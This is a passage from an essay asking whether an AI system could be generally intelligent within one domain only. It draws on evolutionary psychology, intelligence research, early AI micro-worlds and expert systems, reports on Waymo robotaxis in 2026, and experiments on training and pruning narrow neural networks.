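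Fodor thought only "peripheral" systems such as vision were modular. According to *Modularity in cognition*, evolutionary psychologists extended the idea to reasoning, judgment and decision making, a position known as massive modularity. They also used "module" more loosely. Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007), in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program*, trace the term to AI research, where it meant a mechanism organized to perform a particular function. In that sense, a module's domain depends on its function.

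### What a mechanism is for

The anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguished a mechanism's proper domain, the things it evolved to deal with, from its actual domain, everything that now meets its input conditions. Cosmides and Tooby illustrate this with a male robin that attacks a tuft of red feathers. Rival robins are the proper domain of the bird's aggression, but its actual domain also includes the tuft.

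A mechanism can also fail at tasks that seem to fall within its domain. A banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset because the visual system corrects for changes in daylight. It cannot correct for the sodium lamps in many car parks, under which red, green and blue cars all look a muddy brown. Its domain is therefore narrower than "seeing colors" and covers only the kinds of light that human ancestors regularly met.

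Machines did not evolve, so someone has to specify a function for them. If the board-game program's function is to play board games, the delivery round is in its actual domain but not its proper domain. Calling the program "restricted to board games" could refer to either domain. A buyer who wants to know what the program might do needs to know its actual domain.

A mechanism's function does not settle how large its domain is. Philosophers have long argued about a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing. Its mechanism could be for catching flies, food, or small dark things that move, and natural selection would have favored it under all three descriptions. Cosmides and Tooby propose that a mind needs a separate program wherever "the standards for successful behavior are qualitatively different", which gives a way to count domains. Good food and a good mate meet different standards,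 so choosing food and choosing a mate are different domains. They think there may be hundreds or even thousands of domains.

Defining domains by their standards of success works well for food and mates but less well for games. Chess players try to trap a king and Go players try to surround territory, so chess and Go are separate domains if those standards differ qualitatively. But players of both games are trying to win, and a program that receives only "won" or "lost" at the end of each game has the same standard for both.

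### What test scores show

Psychologists who study differences between people use correlations, where 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Charles Spearman introduced the g factor in 1904, explaining scores on each mental test by g plus a factor specific to that test. Kovacs (2016) confirms that researchers reliably find a general factor in mental test scores.

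Later researchers added levels below g. *More than just 1 g* explains that Raymond Cattell divided mental abilities into fluid ones, which depend little on what a person already knows, and crystallized ones, which depend heavily on it. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model grew out of his work and that of John Horn and John Carroll. It is a hierarchy, usually with g at the top, about ten broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones below those. Chollet matches this kind of hierarchy to his scale. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, visual processing and processing speed. Hendrycks's team took its ten cognitive domains from this model.

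Fields such as medicine, driving and chess are not broad abilities. Driving, for example, uses visual processing, reasoning, memory and speed together. Test results don't determine a single way to divide abilities. Another analysis of a large battery of tests found three broad abilities below g, which were verbal ability, perceptual ability and mental rotation.

Researchers can also find a general factor when every test comes from one field. In *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content*, Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) gave 112 students three sets of problems about if-then rules. The rules were arbitrary in one set, concerned precautions against danger in another, and concerned social exchange, in which people trade favors or goods, in the third. Accuracy on arbitrary rules correlated 0.28 with accuracy on precautions and 0.42 with social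 exchange, while precautions and social exchange correlated 0.63 with each other.

In a model with one factor, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. If a, p and s are the loadings for arbitrary rules, precautions and social exchange, then:

a × p = 0.28, a × s = 0.42, p × s = 0.63

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.28 × 0.42 / 0.63, or about 0.19, so a is 0.43. The same method gives 0.65 for p and 0.97 for s. Kaufman and colleagues report the same loadings. They also report that the factor explains 63.4% of the variance in the scores, but the average of the squared loadings is only about 52%. The higher figure matches the share explained by the first principal component, a different calculation that includes some variation specific to individual tests.

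A single factor would have fitted most sets of positive correlations among these three tests, because three equations with three unknowns nearly always have a solution when the correlations are positive. Its good fit is therefore no evidence that if-then reasoning forms one domain. But the correlations themselves do show that students who were accurate on one kind of rule tended to be accurate on the others.

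Showing that the field is separate from others requires tests from outside it. The same students also took six other measures, including geometric puzzles and tests of memory and speed. Correlations between the reasoning tests and these measures ranged from 0.08 to 0.36, which overlaps with the range of correlations among the reasoning tests themselves. For example, accuracy on social exchange correlated more strongly with the geometric puzzles (0.36) than accuracy on precautions did with accuracy on arbitrary rules (0.28). Some of this overlap comes from random error in the test of arbitrary rules, which was the least reliable of the three. Even so, the scores do not clearly separate if-then reasoning from the abilities measured by the other tests.

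A general factor is also weak evidence of how an individual works. A hundred identical copies of the board-game program, trained in the same way, would all get the same scores, so there would be no correlations and no factor, although each copy is a single learner that plays every game. Now suppose the hundred competitors are cabinets of hand-written programs, some with faster computers than others. A faster computer can look further ahead in every game, so the cabinets with faster computers would tend to score higher in all of them. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though no cabinet contains a general game player.

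### Dedicated and improvisational intelligence

Cosmides and Tooby draw boundaries by evolved function, which leads them to distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence is the ability to solve a fixed, predefined set of problems. A desert ant uses it to return home in a straight line after wandering far for food. Improvisational intelligence is the ability to solve novel problems by using facts that may hold only in one place or for a short time. !Kung San hunters in southern Africa poison their arrows with a substance from one local beetle species that is toxic only as a larva. Evolution could not have built that recipe into humans, because most humans have never lived near the beetle.

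They accept that humans have improvisational intelligence but doubt that a purely general problem solver could provide it. One reason is that such a solver would have no standard for success. In their example, an engineer builds a woman and gives her only the criteria for choosing nutritious food, so when she looks for a mate, she picks a goat cheese pizza. They argue that an organism cannot learn what counts as success from its environment, so evolution must build in a separate standard for each kind of problem.

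Their other main reason is combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as choices multiply. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion ten-step plans. A solver that assumes nothing about its problem has no grounds for ignoring any of them. Dedicated programs avoid this because they start with knowledge about their problem, which Cosmides and Tooby call "crib sheets". For example, babies less than ten minutes old turn their eyes toward face-like patterns but not toward scrambled versions.

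That seems to leave only "general ineptitude or narrow competences". They suggest that humans escaped this choice by combining many specialized programs with machinery that records where each piece of information holds. "The mushrooms are edible" is useful knowledge near one camp, but relying on it three miles away could kill someone. General rules of logic can help here because the specialized programs limit the search.

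*Evolution of Domain-Generality* (2003) gives general processes a larger role. It describes domain-general mechanisms as fallible but powerful in uncertain environments that humans did not regularly face as they evolved. Working memory, for instance, can combine information from several modules to solve a new problem. Both sides therefore accept a mixture of general and specialized processes and disagree mainly about how much the general ones contribute.

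Fodor raised a further difficulty for the view that minds are made entirely of modules. Suppose a module handles only social exchanges. Before it can start, some other mechanism has to recognize that a situation is a social exchange, which requires examining situations of many other kinds. That mechanism would be less specialized than the module. A defender can reply that simple cues might trigger the module, but then it will sometimes start in the wrong situations, as the robin's aggression does.

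Neither of Cosmides and Tooby's main arguments rules out a general learner for board games. Each game's rules define winning, so the program does not need a built-in standard of success for each game. It also does not need built-in knowledge of each game's strategy, because one learning method can discover what matters in chess by playing chess, as AlphaZero did. The arguments are stronger against a learner that has to find its own goals and gets few chances to make mistakes.

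### Kanazawa's domain of novelty

The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa accepts dedicated intelligences but thinks Cosmides and Tooby fail to explain how combining them produces general intelligence. In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), he proposes that general intelligence is itself a dedicated mechanism whose domain is evolutionary novelty.

He argues that life on the African savanna changed so little between about 1.6 million and 10,000 years ago that inherited preferences and reactions solved almost every problem. For example, people who ate what tasted good got the calories they needed. But occasionally something happened that evolution had not prepared anyone for, such as lightning setting fire to the bush around a camp, a drought removing every usual food, or a flood leaving someone on the wrong side of a river. If such events were frequent enough,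 natural selection would have favored people who could reason their way out. He thinks general intelligence is important almost everywhere today only because almost everything around us is evolutionarily new.

He therefore predicts that more intelligent people will be better at solving evolutionarily novel problems but no better at solving familiar ones, such as finding a mate, raising children, getting on with relatives or finding the way home.

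Some of his evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a test of if-then reasoning. Suppose the rule is "If a person is drinking alcohol, that person must be at least 21." Each of four cards has a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the visible sides read "beer", "cola", "25" and "17". To check the rule, one must turn over the "beer" and "17" cards. People usually do this well when the rule concerns a social contract and badly when it is abstract.

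Kanazawa cites American students' scores on the SAT, a university admission test. Students who solved an abstract version of a reasoning problem averaged 1,270, while those who failed it averaged 1,187, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. For two versions about social rules, the gaps were only 36 and 9 points. He admits the experimental evidence is "equivocal", since another study found that group differences in performance were the same for both kinds of problem.

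He also analyzed an American survey that included a ten-word vocabulary test, which he used as a rough measure of intelligence. Scores correlated 0.53 with years of schooling and 0.19 with income, both of which he counts as novel. They correlated −0.12 with number of children and almost not at all with ever having married. In an experiment he cites, researchers led 106 people along a winding route through a wood and asked them to find the way back. Success did not correlate with scores on a reasoning test.

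The experiment in the wood is some of Kanazawa's better evidence because it measures an ability, whereas the survey mostly measures what people chose or what happened to them. Someone who spends few evenings with a brother may still be able to get on with him. Kanazawa acknowledges that very intelligent people may not want to marry or have children, but that possibility weakens much of his evidence from family life.

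He also treats family size as a familiar problem or a novel one, depending on what he needs to explain. He presents the negative correlation between vocabulary and number of children as a sign that intelligence gives no advantage in a familiar part of life. Later he suggests that wealthier men do not have more children because they are more intelligent and therefore better at using contraception, which is novel.

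The weakest part of Kanazawa's case is his claim that national differences in average IQ fit his theory because sub-Saharan Africa was the region most familiar to evolving humans. In *On a dubious theory of cross-country differences in intelligence*, Denny examined a 2007 version of the argument and found that it ignored many other considerations, relied on questionable data, and calculated distances between countries as if the earth were flat.

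### An objection and a test

Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, argue that Kanazawa confuses a difference between people with a mechanism inside each person. Psychologists infer g from correlations across many people and could not have discovered it by studying one person. It is not a mechanism that a person could use to solve a problem such as crossing a river.

They compare g with birth weight. Heavier babies may on average become healthier, stronger children, so birth weight could help explain why health and strength are correlated. If nobody could weigh babies, researchers could still infer birth weight from these outcomes with the same statistics they use for g. But g, like birth weight, is a scale on which each person has a position, not a mechanism at work inside a person, as the heart is.

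This removes much of the support that Kanazawa claims from research on g, but it does not prove that people lack a mechanism for novel problems. Borsboom and Dolan consider repairing the theory by assuming that such a mechanism exists and that differences in how well it works cause the differences in g. They think a convincing argument for this is unlikely. Kanazawa could at least derive his predictions about who solves which problems from a repaired theory.

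Kaufman and colleagues tested those predictions with their if-then problems. Students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England, had 20 seconds to read each scenario and 4 seconds to decide whether to turn over each card. The researchers estimated g for 111 of the students from the six other measures, with geometric puzzles, mental rotation and verbal reasoning contributing most.

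| Kind of rule | Example | Decisions scored | Reliability | Correlation of accuracy with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Diet soda has to be in a purple container | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Precaution | Anyone surfing in cold water has to wear a wetsuit | 20 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Social exchange | Anyone who borrows my motorcycle has to wash it | 25 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The students did better on precautions and social exchange than on arbitrary rules, as evolutionary psychologists would expect. But according to Kanazawa, g should have correlated with accuracy only on the arbitrary rules. It correlated with accuracy on all three, and the correlation was lowest for the arbitrary rules. Kaufman and colleagues attribute that lowest correlation mostly to the test's low reliability. Correcting for the reliability of the reasoning tests raises the correlations to about 0.36, 0.44 and 0.51 and leaves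 their order unchanged, although the sample is too small to give the order much weight.

The students were more able than average, and they took the reasoning test only if they had time left after the other tests. The test also left out purely abstract problems, for which Kanazawa's prediction is clearest. Earlier studies that compared abstract and social problems had conflicting results. But in one of them, everyone who solved the abstract version also solved the social one, compared with only 28% of those who failed the abstract version, which is hard to reconcile with two independent abilities.

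Kanazawa could reply that motorcycles and wetsuits did not exist on the savanna, so none of these problems is familiar. He reasoned similarly about a mother who could not read and whose baby died after she prepared formula wrongly, classing the problem as novel because it involved written instructions. But every card in the selection task has writing on it, so if writing makes a problem novel, he would have to discard the results on social rules that support him as well as the results that count against him.

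### Is "novel problems" a domain?

Fires, droughts and floods have little in common except that no inherited reaction deals with them. This makes novelty resemble a leftover category, whose members depend on what the other domains cover. Kanazawa says that if a novel problem kept recurring, evolution would eventually produce a mechanism for it, and the problem would stop being novel. It would then move to another domain without any change in what a person has to do to solve it.

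Some people do specialize in the unexpected. Staff in a hospital emergency department don't know what the next ambulance will bring, and they have skills suited to that, such as deciding quickly who needs help first. But their patients are all ill or injured, whereas Kanazawa's novel problems could concern anything.

Kaufman and colleagues think general intelligence evolved for complex and unpredictable situations, including both novel problems and familiar ones that simple reactions could not handle. They suggest that these situations all rewarded an ability to analyze causes. They argue that natural selection can also work on broad classes of problem, since any regularity in the environment can favor an ability that exploits it. They allow that one could call these situations a domain, but add that "this domain is very broad".

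Novel problems are so broad a category that calling them a "domain" excludes very little. An intelligence confined to them could learn chemistry, tax law and chess, because all three were new to the species. Calling it "domain-specific" describes how it evolved but implies almost no limit on what it can learn. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues, replying to a later article by Kanazawa, reject both the claim that g is an adaptation and the claim that its domain is novelty. Even if Kanazawa were right about evolution, human intelligence would not be a general intelligence restricted to one domain in the way the board-game program is.

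### What a useful boundary requires

"General within this domain" is informative only if people can usually tell from a task's description whether it belongs to the domain, without checking whether the system can do it. Otherwise, any task the system fails can be declared outside the domain. Borderline cases are acceptable, as they are for most words, provided that nobody settles them after seeing the results. "Tasks that Deep Blue can do" fails this requirement, and "evolutionarily novel problems" comes close to failing it, as the disagreement over family size and wetsuits shows.

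A domain's boundary must also admit tasks that nobody has invented yet. If the domain were a fixed list of tasks, a set of hand-written programs could handle all of them. But the boundary must exclude some tasks that other systems can learn and that are no harder than the ones inside. A boundary that excludes only impossible tasks does not restrict anything, and the domain of novelty excludes too little to be useful.

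Tasks whose names begin with B pass all of these tests but don't form a single domain. Anyone can check the spelling, people will invent more of them, and plenty of easy tasks begin with other letters. But their shared initial gives a learner nothing to use. Skill at backgammon doesn't make someone better at baking, and a system's success at both would give little reason to expect success at brain surgery. The tasks in a domain need common features that one learner can exploit, so that its results on some of them help predict its results on the rest. Researchers can test this by checking whether results on half the tasks predict results on the other half better than they predict results on tasks outside the domain.

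Several boundaries may pass the test. Chess variants have more in common with one another than board games do, and board games have more in common than all problems with written rules. A set that passes may not match an everyday category. Shops sell Diplomacy as a board game, but players win it largely by persuading and deceiving one another. The board-game program cannot hold a conversation, so it can be general only over games that players win by their moves alone.

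## Can one domain be mastered without knowledge of the rest of the world?

A good Diplomacy player can tell which promises to believe and guess what a betrayed ally will do next. People learn these skills from the rest of their lives. If most fields are like Diplomacy, a system could not fully master one without competence in many others, so its competence could not be limited to one domain. This objection does not depend on what "general" means.

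Chess is a closed domain because its rules fix in advance everything that can matter. The position and a few facts about earlier moves determine which moves are legal and who has won. The objection concerns open domains, such as law or driving, where a fact about anything may turn out to matter.

### A world of blocks

Around 1970, researchers at MIT tried to build intelligence one small domain at a time. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU controlled a simulated robot arm above a table of colored blocks. A user could type an order in ordinary English, such as to put one block on another, and then ask what the program had done and why. She could also tell SHRDLU which blocks she owned, and it would correctly answer questions about them. But nothing in the program connected owning a block with buying, lending or stealing it.

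Researchers called such a simplified setting a micro-world. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that researchers hoped to make micro-worlds gradually more realistic and combine them until programs approached an understanding of the real world. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this could not work. In *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981), he argued that a micro-world is not a self-contained part of the human world. In a later essay, he described micro-worlds as artificial situations in which only a few features could be relevant, and programmers had decided beforehand which ones.

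Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart base the argument on a distinction between a universe and a world. A universe is a set of connected facts that people can study one piece at a time. For example, an engineer can test a pump on a bench before connecting it to a pipe. A world, such as business or the theater, is a body of purposes, skills and practices that makes sense only against a background of shared human concerns. Someone who knew every rule of accounting might still not understand why a family keeps a loss-making shop open for a grandfather's sake. Dreyfus and Dreyfus conclude that business is a "local elaboration" of the everyday world, so nobody can learn it first and add the everyday world later.

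Storing more facts about everyday life does not obviously help. In 1973, Marvin Minsky proposed giving programs "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a child's birthday party, with slots for the details. But a program needs to recognize a birthday party before it can use the right frame. If it needs another frame to do that, it needs a way to choose that frame, and so on. Dreyfus took this regress as a sign that the whole approach was wrong. Winograd lost faith in AI and began teaching the work of the philosopher Martin Heidegger, one of Dreyfus's main sources, in his computer science course.

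Dreyfus did not dispute SHRDLU's competence with blocks, only the claim that it was a step toward understanding people. The Dreyfus brothers also make an exception that helps the case for domain-restricted general intelligence. They say that doing theoretical physics takes background skills that may be impossible to write down as rules, but that abstract laws can describe the physics itself without mentioning those skills. A field can therefore be part of human life and still have a largely self-contained subject matter.

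Their original target was programs with hand-written rules, whereas modern systems learn from examples. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) argued that the difficulty returns in another form, since a system that learns must group new cases with old ones as people would. They recount what they call a legend about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. It succeeded until researchers tested it on new photographs. In the training pictures, the tanks had appeared on a sunny day and the empty woods on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

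The brothers concluded from this that a network must share the brain's size, structure and socialization to generalize as people do. That goes too far, because large language models usually take an instruction the way its writer meant it, though they have had nothing like a human upbringing. But they learned from text about almost every subject, so their success gives little reason to think that a system trained on one field alone could do the same.

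### Expert systems and the edge of their knowledge

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built thousands of expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules collected from specialists in one field. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named brittleness and the labor of getting knowledge into these systems as the two problems limiting them.

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, describe brittleness as a fall from a plateau. An expert system performs very well until it reaches the edge of its knowledge, and then becomes completely incompetent. People fall too, but from a broader plateau and more gently, because they can use weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try what she knows about electronics in general. If that fails, she can look for the electrical equivalent of a leaking pipe, turn the device off and on,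 or hit it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases has no such general knowledge to fall back on, so it might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body.

Lenat and Feigenbaum infer that to act intelligently in unexpected situations, a system must fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with distant fields. They call this the Breadth Hypothesis, and say they would have called it a principle if they had stronger evidence.

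The car diagnosed with measles is weaker evidence than it seems, because cars are outside dermatology. A skin specialist who cannot repair a car has still mastered her field. Failures with real patients are stronger evidence. Suppose a man's rash appears only on weekdays and only where his uniform touches him. A dermatologist might ask whether his employer has changed laundries, which is part of diagnosing skin disease but depends on knowledge about work and washing clothes.

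Lenat and Feigenbaum also give some of the best evidence that a system can be very good in one field without broad knowledge. They argue that programs owe most of their power to specific knowledge of their subject. Many useful tasks are so narrow that 50 to 1,000 rules can bring a program to the level of a typical practitioner, and roughly doubling that number brings it much of the way to the level of the best experts.

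One example is Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For a compound with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, the limits of three-dimensional space alone allow 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb about mass spectra and the basic principles of chemistry leave 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements then leave a single structure, which Dendral finds without any knowledge of unrelated subjects.

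### A dispute about hospital pumps

A hypothetical lawsuit shows how an open domain draws on other fields. A hospital buys forty pumps that feed drugs into patients' veins. The contract requires them to be accurate to within 5% "in normal hospital use". Eight months later, the hospital refuses to pay the last installment, saying the pumps run too fast. The supplier sues.

Contract law determines which questions a judge must ask, but answering them takes knowledge from outside the law. The judge needs some engineering to work out why the pumps ran fast. A motor may be faulty, or staff may have kept raising the pumps above the beds, which can briefly speed up the flow. Two patients receiving morphine became dangerously drowsy. They may have received too much, or their kidneys may have been failing and unable to clear a normal dose. Whether raising a pump counts as "normal hospital use" depends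 on how nurses move beds through corridors.

Other questions require knowledge that belongs to no profession. The hospital first complained a week after a rival supplier cut its prices, which may be a coincidence. A nurse's handwritten log covers three months of pump checks in the same ink and neat handwriting, including two weeks when she was on holiday. Most adults would suspect that someone wrote the log in one sitting. Before the trial, nobody listing the facts relevant to contract law would have included facts about ink or holidays.

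A lawsuit differs from a micro-world because no list covers all the subjects it might involve. A system's builder could add modules on pumps and kidneys, but the next case might concern racehorses or the smell of a rented flat.

A system built for law would not need to master medicine, because it could call experts, as human lawyers do. But a lawyer still has to know enough to see that a case calls for a kidney specialist and to notice when the specialist dodges a question. No expert witness would have volunteered an opinion about the nurse's holiday. The lawyer therefore needs a little knowledge about nearly everything, even though she needs deep knowledge of only one field.

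### AI-complete problems

Researchers call a task AI-complete if they think only a generally intelligent system could do it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems, which are so closely linked that a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all the others. Erik Mueller similarly claimed, in a 1987 dissertation about daydreaming, that a solution to one AI-complete problem would solve the rest. Yampolskiy later proposed a formal definition, in which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and every other AI problem can be quickly converted into it.

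If contract law were AI-complete, a system that fully mastered it could do everything else as well, so general intelligence restricted to contract law would be impossible. Almost any question with an answer can easily be turned into a question about a contract. For example, two people can sign a contract under which one owes the other $1,000 if a certain Polish translation is accurate, or if a certain bridge can carry a 40-ton truck. Deciding whether the money is owed then requires answering the question about the translation or the bridge.

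But a judge would ask a translator about the Polish and an engineer about the bridge. The conversion works only if mastering contract law includes answering such questions without help, which no human judge can do. It also leaves out physical skills, since a robot could decide lawsuits correctly without being able to sort mail.

People have also proposed driving as an AI-complete problem, but it fits the formal definition less well. A highway authority could in principle put up signs telling drivers to turn left if a mathematical theorem is true. No authority does this, so a car can drive well without being able to prove theorems.

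Predictions about which tasks are AI-complete have a mixed record. Machine translation was once a standard example of an AI-complete task, and large language models now translate well. Those models learned from a wide range of text, so their success does not show that a system confined to translation could have done as well. However, earlier programs that learned mainly from pairs of translated sentences were already useful, so partial success did not require such broad training.

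### Why chess did not need general abilities

Chess once seemed to require general intelligence. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, listed the abilities involved in playing it, including planning, perception, memory, evaluating positions and several kinds of learning. He expected that a program would need such abilities to play well, and that building one would teach researchers about them.

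Chollet explains that this did not happen because, although people use general abilities to learn chess, the game does not require them. An engineer who wants only a strong chess player can take a shortcut, such as searching through enormous numbers of moves, and the resulting program will not help with anything else. Chollet quotes the complaint that whenever a machine succeeds at something, critics say it was not thinking. He answers that people who make this complaint confuse the intelligence engineers showed in creating the chess program with the program they produced.

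A computer can master chess without knowing about the rest of the world because the rules determine which position follows each move and who has won. This also lets it learn by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. In law, by contrast, nobody can generate a million realistic lawsuits with the correct verdicts attached. A driving program can practice in a simulator, but people have to decide what the simulator contains, and they may leave out something that causes an accident.

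Shortcuts also exist in open domains, but they tend to be fragile there. Chollet mentions Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model for a set problem. Winning models are often too specialized for the competition to use on the real version of the problem. Chess has no separate real version, so a shortcut that wins under the rules doesn't have this weakness.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

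Driving is a good test because companies now sell it as a service. The traffic code fits in a booklet, but it cannot list everything that may appear on a road. Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the company was deploying cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, and its cars kept encountering situations they had no script for.

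Waymo prepares each place before it opens there. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes plans to map a city's streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. A visitor from Texas can rent a car in the same city and drive without this preparation, though perhaps badly at first. So people do much of the work of extending Waymo's driverless cars to a new city.

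People also help during trips. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that cars can send requests for guidance to remote staff in unusual situations. The staff supply information, and the car keeps driving itself. *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, by Sims, first reported that the staff took control of the cars, but this was later corrected. At the time of the hearing, Tesla's robotaxis still had a human monitor in each vehicle.

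Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in the United States and the Philippines, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian report from March. By November it had 4,488 cars, or about 64 for each of those assistants, though the fleet was probably smaller in March. So few assistants cannot be secretly driving the whole fleet, but the ratio does not show how often a car requests help. Waymo refused to give precise figures on how often its crews had to go out to stranded vehicles.

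Most of the reported failures involve people interrupting normal traffic. Blasting News counted at least six times that police or firefighters had to move stuck Waymo cars during emergencies. In one case, a fire had slowed traffic on a freeway in Redwood City, California, and a car could not get past even with remote help. A highway patrol officer drove it to a parking lot about half an hour after the call.

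Waymo's cars also had trouble with roadworks. On November 17, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had issued the order after the cars encountered construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then recalled its whole fleet. Its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo had no final fix, so it was keeping the cars off freeways. The cars also failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

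These reports show that Waymo's cars have not mastered every situation that driving involves. They don't show that the cars drive worse than people, because human drivers also stray into closed lanes, and eleven wrong entries mean little without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. The company and its regulators responded to this one failure by narrowing the domain to exclude freeways.

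Waymo has narrowed its domain, but the domain is still open because Waymo cannot remove police officers, fires or school buses from a city. Winograd, by contrast, could leave everything except blocks out of SHRDLU's world. Waymo's service is best described as partial mastery of its domain, in places people have prepared and with other people available when the cars get stuck.

Some of Waymo's research also suggests that knowledge from outside driving is useful. In 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, partly to use what Gemini had already learned about the world. This fits the Breadth Hypothesis, though EMMA is experimental and does not show that Waymo's taxis need such knowledge.

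General knowledge does not guarantee a good decision, either. Blasting News reports that a remote assistant told a Waymo car to drive past a school bus whose warning lights were flashing. She presumably knew what a school bus was, but she may have misread the scene or been in a hurry. More general knowledge would not have helped in either case.

### How much of the rest of the world is needed?

The objection begins with the claim that open domains depend on one another and ends with the much stronger claim that full competence in one requires competence in all. To drive well, a system may need to know that an officer's raised hand overrides a green light, but it doesn't need to be able to interview a witness. The lawyer in the pump case needs to know that failing kidneys can make a normal dose dangerous, but she doesn't need to be able to treat the patient.

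A defender of domain-restricted general intelligence can therefore say that a system may know something about every field and still be able to act in only one. The board-game program's limit was simpler, because it knew nothing outside its game. A system limited to law would know a fair amount of medicine, and a user might get medical advice from it by describing her symptoms as part of a lawsuit. Whether its builders could prevent that depends partly on training. If they could not, the system would have more than "little ability" outside law, and the term would not fit it.

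The objection is stronger against the requirement that such an intelligence can master any task in its domain, including new ones. Almost any fact could matter to some new task in an open domain, so a system that could master every task would need to be able to learn about almost anything. No human lawyer meets that standard either. A system held to the standard of a competent lawyer would still need the common sense that lawyers share with everyone else, which extends beyond law.

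Partial mastery requires much less knowledge of the rest of the world. A program that compares invoices with contract prices can be reliable without knowing why anyone would forge a log, if a person handles the suspicious cases. Dendral and the driverless taxis show that such limited competence can be valuable. But a system that depends on people to recognize and handle whatever its builders did not foresee is not general across its whole domain.

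The objection does not apply to closed domains. In a board game with complete rules, no fact about kidneys or police officers changes which moves are legal, so the board-game program can learn every such game while knowing nothing else.

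## Does training for one domain stay in that domain?

Engineers may not be able to build specialists like the board-game program in other fields. A system might need broad training to become very good at medicine or mathematics, so every strong specialist would also be a generalist. Or training in one field might produce unintended ability in others. Experiments with neural networks, the systems of adjustable numbers ("weights") behind most current AI, offer evidence about both possibilities.

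### Skills that depend on simpler skills

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked how to build systems that are strong in only one field. They observed that the best models for coding and mathematics also know about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis. To find out when this breadth is necessary, they invented a task small enough to control completely.

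In this task, a network receives 64 data digits, each 0 or 1, and four digits that act as switches. Each switch stands for four of the data digits, and no two switches share any. When one switch is on, the network must determine whether the number of 1s among that switch's digits is odd or even. When all four are on, it must do the same for their 16 digits combined. The network is trained only on examples with correct answers and has to learn which digits matter.

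The combined task is far harder than the simple ones. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 digits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. And a network that has found 15 of the 16 digits still does no better than guessing, because the missing digit reverses the answer half the time.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. They trained 40 more on an equal mixture of the combined task and the four simple ones. Of these, 27 learned the combined task, usually within 200 million examples, although only a fifth of their examples were of that task. The mixture probably helps because a network can work out the four simple answers in an early layer and combine them in a later one, so it then has to find the odd-or-even answer for four digits instead of 16. This explanation may be incomplete, because networks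 with only one intermediate layer also learned the combined task in 19 of 40 runs, though more slowly.

So a network that practices only one narrow skill can be unable to learn it. But the broad training in this experiment consisted of four more tasks of the same kind. A comparable board-game learner would fail at chess if it saw only full games, and succeed once it had also practiced small endgames, without ever training outside board games. The experiment would be evidence against domain-restricted general intelligence only if the simpler skills belonged to a different domain. In law they probably do, since people have to learn to read before they can interpret a contract.

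Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and do not know how strong the effect is in real fields. They point out that self-driving cars, unlike chatbots, don't need training on a broad collection of text.

### Cutting a skill out of a trained network

If a skill needs broad training, engineers could train a network broadly and then remove its other skills. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a network. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on networks that had learned two unrelated skills, each combining simpler ones. They pruned the networks, deleting the neurons that mattered least to one skill, and then briefly retrained them on that skill to repair the damage.

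The wanted skill came back, but in many networks part of the unwanted skill could come back too, because the two skills shared neurons to varying degrees. The researchers got better results when, before pruning, they trained the network further on the wanted skill while penalizing it for every neuron with large weights. This shrank the neurons it did not need toward zero. The researchers could then delete more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted skill no matter how many or how few they deleted.

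The researchers also tried pruning on less artificial tasks. They specialized one network in recognizing handwritten even digits and another, the small general language model Llama-3.2-1B, in Python code. In both cases, pruning a general network was more efficient than training a small network from scratch or teaching a small network to imitate a larger one. For Python, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant, once further training had repaired the damage, and there was little sign of separate neurons for Python.

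Michaud and colleagues did not test the pruned digit and code models outside their specialties, and they list this as a limitation. Their Python model is evidence that a general model is a good starting point for a specialist, but the pruned model may have retained a good deal of knowledge about unrelated subjects.

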